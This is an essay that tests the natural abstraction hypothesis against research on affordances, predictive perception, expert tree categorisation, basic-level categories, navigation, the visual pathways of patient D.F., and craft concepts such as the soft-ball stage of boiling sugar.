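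Anthony Chemero regards an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and a feature of its surroundings, much as "taller than" is a relation between two people. He rejects the view that affordances are dispositions, because a disposition never fails in the right conditions, whereas a person can trip on a step she is able to climb. His account allows for failure by treating affordances as partly a matter of norms, of doing something well or badly. Lobo and colleagues think this creates a new difficulty, because it is hard to see how the laws of optics could specify a norm.

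The argument about shared concepts depends little on which account is right. On either account, whether someone can climb a step depends on the step and the person, and anyone who has measured them can work out the answer.

### Stairs, doorways and bumblebees

In 1984 Warren tested whether people judge steps in proportion to their own legs. He showed steps of various heights to a short group and a tall group and asked which ones they could climb. The tall group accepted higher steps. But when Warren took the height that each group judged climbable half the time and divided it by leg length, Lobo and colleagues report, the difference disappeared. The limit was about 0.88 of leg length, as a simple model of the body predicts:

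limit = L + U − K

L is the length of the whole leg, U the length of the upper leg and K the length of the lower leg. When someone stands on one straight leg, her hip is at height L. If she raises the other thigh as far as possible, her knee is U above the hip and her foot hangs K below the knee, so the foot is at height L + U − K. With a 40-centimetre upper leg and a 50-centimetre lower leg, the foot can be at most 80 centimetres high, or 0.89 of the leg's length.

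Warren also measured how much energy people used on stairs with risers of different heights, and asked other participants which stairs looked more comfortable. For both short and tall people, climbing took the least energy when the risers were 0.26 of leg length, and the preferred risers were 0.25 of leg length.

Warren and Suzanne Whang did a similar study of doorways in 1987, using gaps from 35 to 70 centimetres wide. In one experiment, large and small adults walked through the gaps. In another, people looked at a gap from five metres away with one eye and judged whether they could walk through without turning their shoulders. Warren reports that in each experiment larger people needed wider gaps, but the two groups switched at the same ratio of gap width to shoulder width. He describes the same pattern in bumblebees, which turn sideways to get through narrow gaps because their bodies are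 half as long as their wingspan.

| Behaviour | Ratio | Value at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a step too high to climb | riser to leg length | 0.88 |
| People turn their shoulders while walking | gap to shoulder width | 1.3 |
| People judge a gap too narrow | gap to shoulder width | 1.16 |
| Bumblebees turn sideways in flight | gap to wingspan | 2 |

These values don't all measure the same thing. The 1.3 figure includes a safety margin for swaying, since a careful person can walk straight through a narrower gap. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that some researchers record the limit of what people can do, while others record the point at which people change what they do. They propose treating an affordance as a probability of success. A probability fits the theory of action better, because whether a 90 per cent chance of success is good enough depends on what happens if the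 person fails.

### A far summary and a leg

The stairs are a favourable case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Anyone across the street can see a riser's height, and it doesn't depend on the grain of the stone. Whether a person can climb it depends on that height and on her leg. In general, an affordance of this kind has the form

affordance = g(f(X), a)

where f(X) is the far summary of the object X and a describes the agent's body. Two people of different sizes agree about the height in centimetres and disagree about whether they can climb it, and each can work out the other's answer. If every affordance had this form, minds with different bodies could share all their concepts of objects, and each would need only a few extra facts about itself.

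Gibson wouldn't have accepted that people perceive the height first and then divide by a leg. The doorway study suggests how the light could supply a ratio directly. Let E be the observer's eye height and G the width of a gap at distance d. She looks down at an angle α from the horizon to the bottom of the gap, and the gap spans an angle of 2β from side to side. Then tan α = E/d and tan β = G/2d, so the distance cancels:

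G/E = 2 tan β / tan α

Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so a gap of 1.16 shoulder widths is 0.29 eye heights. To test whether people use the ratio of gap width to eye height, Warren and Whang secretly raised the floor beyond the viewing hole. If the false floor is 20 centimetres high, someone whose eyes are 160 centimetres above the real floor sees the angles normally seen from a height of 140 centimetres. A 41-centimetre gap then gives the same ratio as a 46-centimetre gap normally would. As predicted, people accepted narrower gaps than they had with the normal floor, and their limit was again 0.29 of the apparent eye height.

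So the observer may never represent the width in centimetres, but the information still comes from the gap's size and her own, and she has to learn how her eye height relates to her shoulders. That relation changes when she puts on a backpack. Franchak and Adolph (2014) studied pregnant women, who adjusted their decisions about which doorways they could squeeze through as their bodies grew. People who put on an artificial belly judged very badly until they had tried some doorways. Leonard Mark found that standing on ten-centimetre blocks made people misjudge which seats they could use, and that they improved without sitting down, as long as they could move about. One body measurement isn't always enough. The leg-length ratio fails for older adults because the highest stair they can climb also depends on their strength.

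These complications all concern a, the agent's part of the formula. Other affordances depend on details that f(X) leaves out:

- *Grip.* A person can stand on a slope of angle θ only if the friction coefficient between her soles and the ground is at least tan θ, which is 0.36 for a slope of 20 degrees. Rubber usually exceeds this on dry rock and falls far short of it on wet ice. The angle is visible from across a valley, but friction depends on a thin layer where two surfaces touch.
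- *Weight.* A closed box looks the same whether it holds books or pillows. Geoffrey Bingham and colleagues found that people can pick out the ball they will throw farthest, but they do so by hefting the balls.
- *Compliance.* Gibson mentions quicksand that looks like sand. He also describes crawling infants who patted a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop and still wouldn't go out on it. The light indicated a fall, while their hands could feel a floor.

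For these affordances, no function g(f(X), a) exists, because the same boots can grip one slope and slip on another with the same far summary. Sight often helps, since ice shines and wet moss has a recognisable colour. But such clues only make one answer more likely, so a careful walker tests the ground with part of her weight. The tenant's lock is an extreme case because its far summary is empty.

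Some animals have organs for sensing information that is available only at close range. Warren describes an African fish that produces a weak electric field and senses objects up to 12 centimetres away by how they distort it. The width of the distortion on the fish's skin depends on both the object's size and its distance, but the ratio of the distortion's steepest slope to its peak depends on distance alone for most shapes and materials. Living things also distort the timing of each pulse, so the fish can tell prey from stones. At 50 centimetres, the fish would get none of this information, and in muddy water it might not see the prey either.

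### Whether the light explains too much or too little

In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that Gibson's appeal to the light was either empty or incomplete. If a theorist may say that people recognise shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, the theory can "explain" every successful perception in the same way and predicts nothing. If people can pick up only properties that the light really carries, they must also know which objects go with which patterns of light in order to recognise the shoe, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that using this knowledge is inference.

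Turvey and colleagues replied in the same year that only laws of nature can make a pattern specify a property. This answers the first complaint, and the false-floor experiment shows that the answer can be tested. The horizon ratio was a specific candidate for such a pattern, it predicted an error of a particular size, and the results could have contradicted it. Warren replies to the second complaint that a fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics as long as its body suits the water. Similarly, a visual system can respond correctly to patterns without containing beliefs about what causes them. Inference and tuning may then be two descriptions of one mechanism, so the dispute matters mainly where they lead to different experiments.

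But the restriction to laws excludes much of everyday life. No law of optics connects a red box with a postal service. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, therefore count any regularity as information if one thing makes another likely. Light reflected from an unopened can specifies the can by law, and the can indicates beer because breweries normally label their cans correctly. A brewery may make a mistake, but people still reach for the can. This broader definition covers postboxes and shoes, but it drops the requirement that P(property | pattern) be close to 1. Information in this sense is close to ordinary correlation, and a perceiver who relies on correlations is making something very like a prediction.

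Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, dispute the apparent need for an inner stand-in for things that are out of sight, such as beer in a closed refrigerator. They imagine somebody who always walks round a sideboard in her hallway and keeps to the same curve in the dark after someone has removed it. If she needed no inner model of the sideboard while it was there, its removal can't have given her one. The example shows that an object's absence alone doesn't prove that an agent is using inference, though in this case her habit has become useless.

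### Predicting a step and catching a ball

*Predictive processing* is a family of theories, associated with Karl Friston and Andy Clark among others, in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses. Higher levels of the brain send predictions down, lower levels send back the errors, and the brain adjusts its guess to reduce them. How much it adjusts depends on how reliable the signal is. If someone expects a step of height m, with variance v, and her eyes indicate a height y, with variance w, her best estimate is

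(w·m + v·y) / (v + w)

Suppose she expects the step to be 18 centimetres, give or take 1, and it is really 22. In dim light her eyes are accurate to within 2 centimetres, so she estimates 18.8 and may trip. In good light they are accurate to within half a centimetre, so she estimates 21.2.

In these theories, action uses the same machinery. The brain predicts how it will feel when the foot lands on the step, and the muscles move the leg until the prediction comes true. These predictions include pressure on the sole and stretch in the calf, which affect nothing far away. Summaries of what matters at a distance would be enough for a mind that predicted only distant things, but a mind that steers its body by prediction also has to predict what happens at its skin.

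Gibson's followers and the prediction theorists expect different mistakes. On the predictive account, expectations should pull judgements towards what is usual, and more so in poorer light. On Gibson's account, judgements should follow a specifying pattern even when the result is unusual, and an animal without such a pattern should move to get one. Warren reports that bumblebees do move, flying from side to side in front of a gap about twice if it is two wingspans wide and ten times if it is narrower than one. But the predictive account also gives an animal reason to look longer when it is unsure.

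Another of his experiments has the same ambiguity. People in virtual reality walked towards a target while the visual motion indicated a heading 10 degrees away from their real one. When only the target was visible in the dark, they headed for where it appeared to be and so walked in a curve. Their paths straightened as the researchers added textured surfaces, which means people were relying more on the visual motion. Prediction theorists can say the brain gives more weight to more reliable signals. Neither theory had specified the weights in advance, so the result fits both. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* brings the two sides closer still, because it describes people as reducing uncertainty when they learn affordances.

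Catching a ball separates them better. A fielder might predict where it will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that she doesn't have to. Without air resistance, a ball that is in the air for a time T has height gt(T − t)/2 after a time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is u, it is still u(T − t) away from the place where it will land. For someone standing at that place, the ball's angle of elevation φ satisfies

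tan φ = gt / 2u

so tan φ rises at a constant rate. If the rate increases, the ball will go over her head, and if it decreases, the ball will fall short. She can run so as to keep the rate constant, and will then meet the ball without ever knowing where it was going to land. This is feedback control. In a 1996 experiment by Raôul Oudejans and colleagues, people judged fly balls better while running than while standing still. The finding counts against the idea that fielders make a forecast from one spot and then carry it out. It counts less against predictive processing, which also treats moving as a way of getting information.

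### Whether fitness beats truth

Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash made the strongest version of the claim that perception is for use. Their 2015 *interface theory* compares the things people see to icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps a user open a file, although the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. They argue that evolution favors useful percepts, which need not resemble the world at all.

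In their simulations, simple animals competed against each other. Each territory held between 0 and 100 units of something like water, where too little or too much is harmful, and each animal had only four possible percepts. Animals that saw the truth used one percept for each quarter of the range: 0–25, 25–50, 50–75 and 75–100. Interface animals used one for each of four levels of payoff, so 10 units and 90 units looked the same to them. The interface animals drove the others to extinction. Hoffman's group later proved a "fitness beats truth" theorem, which compares an animal that estimates the likeliest state of the world with one that registers only the expected payoff. If there are n possible percepts and the payoffs are picked at random, the second animal does strictly better with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is a third for four percepts and about 98 per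 cent for a hundred.

A defender of Gibson replied in 2021 that the simulations used the wrong standard of truth. In them, perception counted as accurate only if it tracked physical quantities, such as litres. On Gibson's account, an animal perceives what the water affords an animal of its kind. That is a real fact about the water and the animal, and it rises and falls with the payoff. The defender can therefore still call the perception true, but concedes the point that matters for shared concepts, which is that the useful groupings depend on the animal.

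The theorem is less damaging to shared structure than it appears, because each animal in it has a single payoff function. Suppose an animal chooses between two territories picked at random. On some days the payoff is 100 at 50 units and falls evenly to zero at both ends. On other days more is always better, and the payoff equals the amount. The average payoffs are:

| Four percepts for | Days when 50 is best | Days when more is better | Both equally often |
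|---|---|---|---|
| the amount | 62.5 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| the payoff when 50 is best | 65.6 | 50 | 57.8 |

Choosing blindly would average 50. The interface animal wins slightly on the days it evolved for and does no better than choosing blindly on the others. It could switch to a different set of percepts when its needs change, but then its sense organs would have to track the amount of water so that it could group the amounts in a new way. Animals with many uses for water thus have a reason to perceive how much there is, and different species may end up sharing that concept.

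## What human categories and skills show

People use trees, like water, in many ways, and "tree" is one of Wentworth's examples of a concept that summarises what matters far away. If he is right, people who work with trees in very different ways should still sort them into much the same groups. *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (1997), by the psychologists Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch and John Coley and the anthropologist Scott Atran, comes close to testing this directly.

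### Three jobs and forty-eight trees

Their 24 experts all worked around Chicago. Five were taxonomists, who did research and taught. Nine were landscapers, who chose trees and decided where to put them. Ten were maintenance workers, who planted, pruned and treated trees in parks and streets and removed the dying ones. According to Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) in *Tall is typical*, each expert received 48 cards with the names of local species and had to "put together the trees that go together by nature". The experts then merged their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones and explained their reasons. This gave the researchers a branching diagram for each expert. Two species counted as similar if they were only a few links below a group that contained both.

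All three kinds of expert sorted the trees mainly by botanical kinship or physical form, and a statistical test confirmed that they broadly agreed about which species were alike. The taxonomists' diagrams had a correlation of 0.97 with scientific classification and contained no groups based on use. The landscapers made the most use-based groups, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main use-based group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need constant attention.

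*Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) reports that the landscapers reasoned from botanical kinship, rather than from the groups they used for work, when asked whether a biological property of one kind of tree would also hold for another. The maintenance workers used the same grouping to sort trees and to answer these questions.

So far, these findings support the natural abstraction hypothesis. An oak's species predicts a great deal about other oaks miles away, and people with different jobs all noticed it. But they also had categories that came from their jobs. To find out how much people's jobs affected their concept of "tree" itself, Lynch and colleagues asked the same experts, and 20 students, how good an example of a tree each species was.

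| Species | Usual height | Times that experts called it a weed tree | Experts' rank | Students' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 20 m | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Sugar maple | 21 m | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| American elm | 21 m | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tulip tree | 13 m | 1 | 18 | 48 |
| Eastern cottonwood | 27 m | 11 | 29 | 32 |
| Siberian elm | 18 m | 11 | 33 | 15 |
| Tree of heaven | 15 m | 14 | 41 | 43 |
| Amur maple | 5 m | 0 | 46 | 1 |

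These experts' best examples were very tall trees that weren't weedy, whereas psychologists had generally assumed that the best example of a natural category is its most average member. With other factors held constant, the ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with height, −0.59 with weediness, and only 0.35 with similarity to other trees. The cottonwood, the tallest species on the list, ranked 29th. The maintenance workers paid attention mostly to weediness, while the taxonomists and landscapers also used height, but the ratings of any two groups had a correlation of at least 0.75.

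Height is a clear example of information at a distance, since anyone across a field can see it. Lynch and colleagues couldn't find a goal that height served for the experts, and suggested that it may simply be what separates trees from shrubs. "Tree" is an odd botanical category, because an oak is more closely related to a rose than to a pine. Trees share a way of growing, and height is its most obvious sign.

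The category of weed trees is different. Experts called seven species weed trees at least ten times each, and no other species more than six times. The seven include the Siberian elm but not the American elm, and the box elder (a maple) but not the sugar maple. They all drop branches, clog gutters, stain pavements or sprout where nobody wants them. These habits are inherited, so a tree's species predicts them anywhere. Stained pavements and weak wood are grouped together because the same worker has to deal with both, though an ecologist might also group several of the seven as fast colonisers.

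The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar a species seemed. They rated the Amur maple highest although few of them had heard of it, presumably because they knew of other maples, and the tulip tree lowest. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran describe a survey at the same university in which fewer than half the students said they had heard of the tulip tree, though it is common around the campus. They also cite a study of quotations in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, in which the use of "tree" fell by 26 per cent between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the use of names such as "oak" and "maple" fell by 50 per cent. The trees' shapes and leaves still provide the same information at a distance, but people who have no use for it mostly don't pick it up.

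### What a sick birch predicts

Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, gave the three kinds of expert puzzles about newly discovered diseases. In one, disease A affects white pine and weeping willow, disease B affects white birch and river birch, and the experts had to say which disease was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. Someone who reasons from the branching diagram should say A, because pine and willow are far apart in it and a disease that attacks both can probably attack many other trees. On such puzzles the taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86 per cent of the time and the landscapers 71 per cent, but the maintenance workers only 27 per cent. The maintenance workers often argued that birches fall ill easily and people plant them everywhere, so disease B would have more chances to spread.

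The researchers found the same split when they asked American students and Itzaj Maya villagers in Guatemala about diseases of mammals. The students chose the more varied pair 96 per cent of the time and the Maya 35 per cent. One Maya woman chose a disease of rats and mice over one of tapirs and squirrels. She said that rats and mice are companions and could pass it on, whereas a tapir and a squirrel would probably have caught theirs from a bat. The Maya did understand the value of a varied sample, because when buying corn they preferred to check cobs from two different bags rather than two from the same bag.

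Contagion and inherited traits both extend over long distances, so neither is close-range detail. The same trees can be grouped one way to predict inherited traits well and another way to predict epidemics well. This is a difficulty for the hypothesis because a far summary must by definition be sufficient for both predictions, but people seem to keep the two groupings separate and use whichever they have learned to trust through their work.

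Evidence about birds supports convergence more strongly. Medin and Atran report that American birdwatchers, Americans without special knowledge and Itzaj Maya each sorted pictures of 104 birds. The groups broadly agreed on which birds belong together, though each also had its own habits. For birds from the Chicago area, the average correlation with scientific classification was 0.60 for the birdwatchers, 0.45 for the Maya and 0.38 for the other Americans. So the Maya, who had never lived among these birds, came closer to the biologists than the non-expert Americans, who had. Birds fall into real groups that people can discover, and people who deal with birds discover more of this structure, even among unfamiliar birds.

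### Why people say "chair"

A person can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair, but usually says "chair". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the basic level and argued that the world itself favours it. Feathers tend to come with wings, and things that look like chairs tend to be good for sitting on. Such attributes occur in bundles, and on their account a basic category is the most general one that still captures a whole bundle. They scored a category C by adding up how strongly each of its attributes x₁, x₂, … indicates it:

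V(C) = Σ P(C | xᵢ)

Suppose chairs share nine attributes, each indicating a chair with probability 0.8. The score for "chair" is then 7.2. All furniture shares perhaps three attributes, so "furniture" scores only 2.7 even if each indicates furniture with probability 0.9. Kitchen chairs may share ten attributes, but other chairs have most of them too. If each indicates a kitchen chair with probability 0.2, the score is 2.

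This resembles a natural latent. A few of a chair's attributes are enough to identify it, and someone who knows it is a chair can predict most of the others. But the attributes needn't be far from one another, or from the person who notices them.

One measure Rosch and colleagues used was bodily movement. They gave 200 students the names of objects and three minutes per name to write down every muscle movement they would make when using the object. Twenty students saw each name. A movement counted as shared if at least four of them described the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the same action. As a check, another class watched people sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail, and described much the same movements.

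| General name | Shared movements | At the next level down (chair, hammer, apple, maple) | At the lowest level (kitchen chair, claw hammer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tool | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Fruit | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tree | 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

People sit down on all chairs in roughly the same way, kitchen chairs included, but there is almost nothing they do with furniture in general. Objects begin to share an outline and many attributes at the same level of category where they begin to share movements, so looking and handling lead to the same category. This favours the hypothesis, with one reservation. Carpenters make chairs to fit human bodies, so we should expect the shape that is easy to recognise to be one that people sit on in the same way. An animal with another kind of body might see the outline just as clearly and share none of the movements.

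The researchers had expected "maple" and "oak" to be basic, partly because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that people in traditional societies treat that level as the natural one. For the students, the basic category was "tree". They knew little about maples that wasn't true of trees in general, and they interacted with maples and oaks in the same ways. A tree surgeon would presumably have answered differently, and Rosch and colleagues themselves wondered whether a fish specialist would find trout and salmon basic. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested experts and found that, in the experts' own field, the lower categories were as distinct from one another as the basic ones. Tanaka and Philibert (2022) describe the same shift toward lower categories in people who specialise in birds, cars or dogs.

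Yet the students resembled the villagers in one respect. Coley and colleagues asked both groups how confidently they would extend an unknown property, such as an enzyme or a disease, from a narrower category to a wider one. For the Maya and the students alike, confidence stayed high up to the level of "oak" or "trout" and fell sharply at "tree" or "fish". The students expected oaks to have a lot in common without knowing what. They may have got this expectation from language, since names like "red oak" imply that oaks form a kind. Medin and Atran think language isn't the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared with names that lack this clue, such as dog, poodle and toy poodle. Either way, the two groups agreed on which categories have many shared properties to summarize.

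### Things to sell at a garage sale

Some categories are not based on bundles of shared attributes. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people make up to reach a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale. An old lamp, a pair of skis and a fondue set share hardly any attributes beyond being unwanted and saleable. Barsalou found that these categories are much less established in memory than "fruit" or "furniture".

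A category improvised for a goal can become permanent if the goal recurs. "Street tree" was probably improvised once, but it is now a standard category for landscapers. Food is a more familiar example. In work that Solomon and colleagues review, people classified food both by type, such as fruit or meat, and by occasion, such as snacks or breakfast. They used the type to judge what a food would do in the body, and the occasion to judge when somebody would eat it or what it might cost.

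Use can also change a category that people learned for another purpose. In an experiment by Brian Ross, which the same review describes, participants learned to diagnose invented diseases from sets of symptoms. They then learned to choose treatments, which depended on only some of the symptoms. Afterwards, they made more accurate diagnoses from the symptoms that had guided treatment than from the others. They also named those symptoms faster and thought they had seen them more often. Although the diseases had not changed, the participants' idea of each one had shifted towards the symptoms they used to choose treatments.

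### Islands that move

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes a larger difference in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia traditionally crossed the open Pacific without charts or instruments. They pictured the canoe as standing still while the islands moved past it. To keep track of a voyage, the navigator chose an island off to one side of the route, usually out of sight, and imagined it moving backwards along the horizon under a series of points where known stars rise and set.

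The navigators sometimes used a third island that didn't exist, so some Western scholars must have been wrong to take it for an emergency refuge. The navigators, in turn, had great trouble seeing what a chart drawn from above was supposed to show.

A little geometry shows what the imagined island does. Suppose the voyage is 100 miles long and the island lies 50 miles to the side of its midpoint. After x miles, the island's direction is an angle β ahead of a line straight out from the canoe's side, where

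tan β = (50 − x)/50

The angle to the island goes from 45 degrees ahead to 45 degrees behind. If the horizon has 32 evenly spaced star points, the island passes through eight intervals. The canoe travels 16.6 miles while the island crosses the first interval, but only 9.9 miles while it crosses the fourth. Each interval is a unit of progress, and a navigator who can judge the canoe's speed always knows which interval the island is in.

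Anyone who knows either β or x can work out the other, so the chart and the moving island hold the same information about distant things. In this respect the hypothesis does well, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about variables that each of two minds can recover from the other's, and these two qualify. But the world doesn't settle the form in which a mind keeps the information. A person in a canoe needs a form she can update by looking at the horizon, while a person with a chart table needs one she can draw. The scholars were competent and knew where the islands were, but they still misread what they were studying. Engineers who hope to recognise human concepts inside a machine could make the same mistake with a concept that translates perfectly into one of their own.

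### A card and a slot

All these studies relied on what people could say, sort or rate, but much of what people know about nearby things never appears in such responses. The most famous evidence comes from D.F., a woman who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide in 1988. She could still see colour and fine texture but could no longer recognise objects by their shape.

Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues tested her in 1991 with a slot in an upright disc that they could turn to any angle. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, without reaching for it, her answers were close to random. They then asked her to post the card through the slot, and she turned it correctly as she reached and put it in almost as well as anybody else. Similarly, she couldn't show the widths of different blocks with her finger and thumb, but when she picked a block up, her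 grip opened to suit its width.

If the card fits whenever it is within 10 degrees of the right angle, posting it requires choosing among nine orientations, which takes about 3.2 bits of information. D.F.'s hand movements reflected that information, but her reports of the angle contained almost none of it.

Goodale and Milner explained this by proposing that one visual pathway, running from the back of the brain down into the temporal lobe, identifies things, while a second, running up into the parietal lobe, guides movement. D.F.'s damage was mainly in the first pathway. People with damage to the second can have the opposite problem, in which they can describe a slot's angle but miss the slot when they reach for it.

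Later findings complicated the case. Scans showed some damage to D.F.'s second pathway as well, and in 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that her grip no longer matched a block's width when a mirror setup left her fingers closing on empty air. Goodale's group replied that she needs to touch something at the end of the movement, but that its width doesn't have to match the block she sees. This suggests that touch helps keep the skill working but doesn't supply the measurement of width.

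### Whether the hand is fooled

If everybody has two pathways, healthy people should sometimes reach accurately for an object whose size they misjudge by eye. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by big ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale had people reach for such discs and found that how wide they opened their hands depended mostly on a disc's real size. For years textbooks cited this as proof that the illusion doesn't affect grasping.

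Volker Franz and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that the comparison was unfair because people had judged both discs together, which strengthens the illusion, but had picked up one at a time. When people also judged one disc at a time, the illusion affected their judgments and grasps about equally. Defenders of the two pathways suggested that the surrounding circles might affect grasping because the fingers avoid them as obstacles. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016, in a replication with 144 people in four laboratories. They found that the illusion did affect grasping and that avoiding obstacles couldn't explain the effect.

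So the popular claim that this illusion fools people's judgment but not their hand movements is probably wrong. The argument about concepts needs only the weaker claim that people can use a detail to guide their actions without being able to report it. D.F.'s case still supports that, although she is one person with an unusual injury.

### Robots without a map

Perhaps, then, a theory of concepts can leave out close-range detail. The locksmith, the billiard player and D.F. all use such detail, but through skill rather than concepts. Wentworth claimed that human concepts summarize what matters far away, but he did not claim this about reflexes.

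The roboticist Rodney Brooks showed how much a robot can do without anything that looks like a concept. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he argued that a robot can use the world as its own model, by sensing it again whenever it needs to know something. His laboratory's robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for distant places, but no central map. A robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from people's offices, though no part of it held a description of a can that another part could read. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers.

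The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that this method has a limit. As Degenaar and Myin explain their view, two kinds of problem call for inner stand-ins. One involves absent things, which can't be sensed again on demand, and the other involves things that belong together but have little in common physically. Weed trees are an example of the second kind, since a dropped branch and a purple stain on the pavement look nothing alike. Degenaar and Myin don't think either kind settles the matter. They argue that if seeing a thing takes no inner stand-in, then imagining it may only mean partly repeating what we do when we see it.

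Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, drew the line in a different place. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) describes his example of a sunflower that turns to follow the sun and stops when the sun goes behind a tree. This sunflower is too closely tied to the light for us to say that it represents anything. A "super-sunflower" would keep turning at a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun was hidden. After 20 minutes, it would have turned five degrees without any light to guide it, and would be facing roughly the right way when the sun reappeared. Smith takes this to be the simplest ancestor of representation.

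Smith's second example comes from computing. A machine stores a string of 32 bits along with a count of how many are ones, say 19. If stray radiation flips a bit, the count no longer matches and the machine can detect the error. The count would be useless if it were unrelated to the string, and also if it changed automatically with the string, because the two would then always match. Representing requires a position between these extremes, which Smith calls the middle distance. In a world made entirely of meshed gears, nothing could represent anything else, because every part would move with every other.

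D.F. fits this surprisingly well. When Goodale and colleagues showed her a block, hid it and made her wait two seconds before reaching, her grip no longer matched its width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the block after a much longer wait. Her skill worked like the ordinary sunflower's, and she seems to have lost, among other things, the ability to remember a shape once it was out of view.

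In its most attractive form, the reply is that concepts are for things we are out of touch with, so they should naturally hold the kind of information that survives separation. But the separation in Smith's examples can be very small. The note and the string may sit side by side on one chip, and a single flipped bit in the string may affect nothing else until somebody reads it. The note must be independent of the string, which is possible at any distance. Similarly, a potter who goes to lunch is out of touch with the clay on the bench, but can still think about how damp it will be when she gets back.

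### Soft ball and leather-hard

Whether people have concepts of close-range detail is then an empirical question. According to Solomon and colleagues, people use concepts not only to sort things but also to infer, explain, plan, learn, communicate and build further concepts. Skilled trades are a good place to look for words that people use in all these ways for details within arm's reach.

Cooks have a set of categories for boiling sugar. As water boils off, the syrup gets hotter and sets harder when it cools. To test it, a cook drops a little into cold water and squeezes it. At about 112 to 116 °C, the syrup forms a ball that flattens between the fingers, which cooks call the soft-ball stage. At about 146 to 154 °C, it forms brittle threads, which they call the hard-crack stage. A cook can infer from "soft ball" that the syrup will make fudge and not lollipops, plan to take the pan off the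 heat a little early, and explain a failed batch to an apprentice. The stage leaves a trace in the finished sweet, but its name describes how a drop of syrup feels between the fingers, and it covers a range of four degrees that nobody could detect from across the street.

Potters call clay leather-hard when it is stiff enough to keep its shape but still damp enough to carve or attach a handle to. Surgeons use a more exact category when they remove a gallbladder. They have to cut the duct that leads out of it and spare the main bile duct close by, which is easy to mistake for the first. In 1995 Steven Strasberg and colleagues named a condition for cutting, the "critical view of safety". The surgeon must clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the area, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see only two structures entering the gallbladder. Trainees memorize these three parts,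 and a colleague can check them in a photograph. News that a patient recovered well can reach people far from the operation, but the surgeon has to know how many structures enter the gallbladder before cutting.

Some distinctions that look like pure skill can be taught in words. Telling male from female day-old chicks was long a standard example of knowledge that nobody could put into words, because it took years of practice. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) showed beginners photographs of the relevant part of the chick, then told them where to look and what difference in shape to look for. The beginners' accuracy rose from about 60 to 84 per cent on pictures that included some rare and difficult cases. A page of instructions gave them the concept but not most of the skill, since they still couldn't pick up a live chick and sex it in half a second, as professionals do.

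The two usually go together. The surgeon's three conditions don't specify how hard to pull on the tissue, and "soft ball" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze. Much of that detail may never become a concept, and the reply is right about this part of human ability. But it is wrong as a general rule, because people do form concepts of close-range detail when they have to plan around it, check it or teach it. Once they have named it, they can pass on the name without the detail, so a language model or someone who has never boiled sugar can learn the name from a book.

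A supporter of Wentworth could insist that "soft ball" is only a label for a skill, but that would make the hypothesis true by the definition of "concept", and no study of cooks or surgeons could count against it. Wentworth's milder claim, about most human concepts, is less threatened by such examples, since the vocabulary of any one trade is small. But ordinary speech also has many words like "sticky", "loose", "sharp", "ripe" and "slippery", which children learn early and use mainly for things they can touch.

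## Natural concepts at every scale, as a reply

Words like "sticky" and "ripe" count against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if "far" means something like the other side of a room. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* leaves the choice of nearby variables open, so a defender can reply that any system X, like the gear, has a far summary fᵣ(X) for every radius r. At ten metres, all that matters about a key in a lock is whether the door opens, but at a millimetre the teeth of the key matter too. A locksmith works at close range and uses the small-radius summaries, while her neighbours use the large-radius ones, but they all get their concepts from the world.

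The summaries are also nested. Anything more than ten metres from the key is more than a millimetre from it as well, so the summary at a millimetre must contain the summary at ten metres. As r grows, fᵣ(X) can lose information but never gain any. A surgeon and an astronomer might then hold different parts of a single sequence of summaries that would be the same for every mind.

### Steps and slopes

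One can test whether that sequence contains distinct levels by plotting the surviving information against distance r. Since a summary can only lose information as r grows, a flat stretch in the plot means that the summary stays the same, so agents working anywhere within that stretch need the same concepts. If the plot slopes steadily, every change of distance changes the summary.

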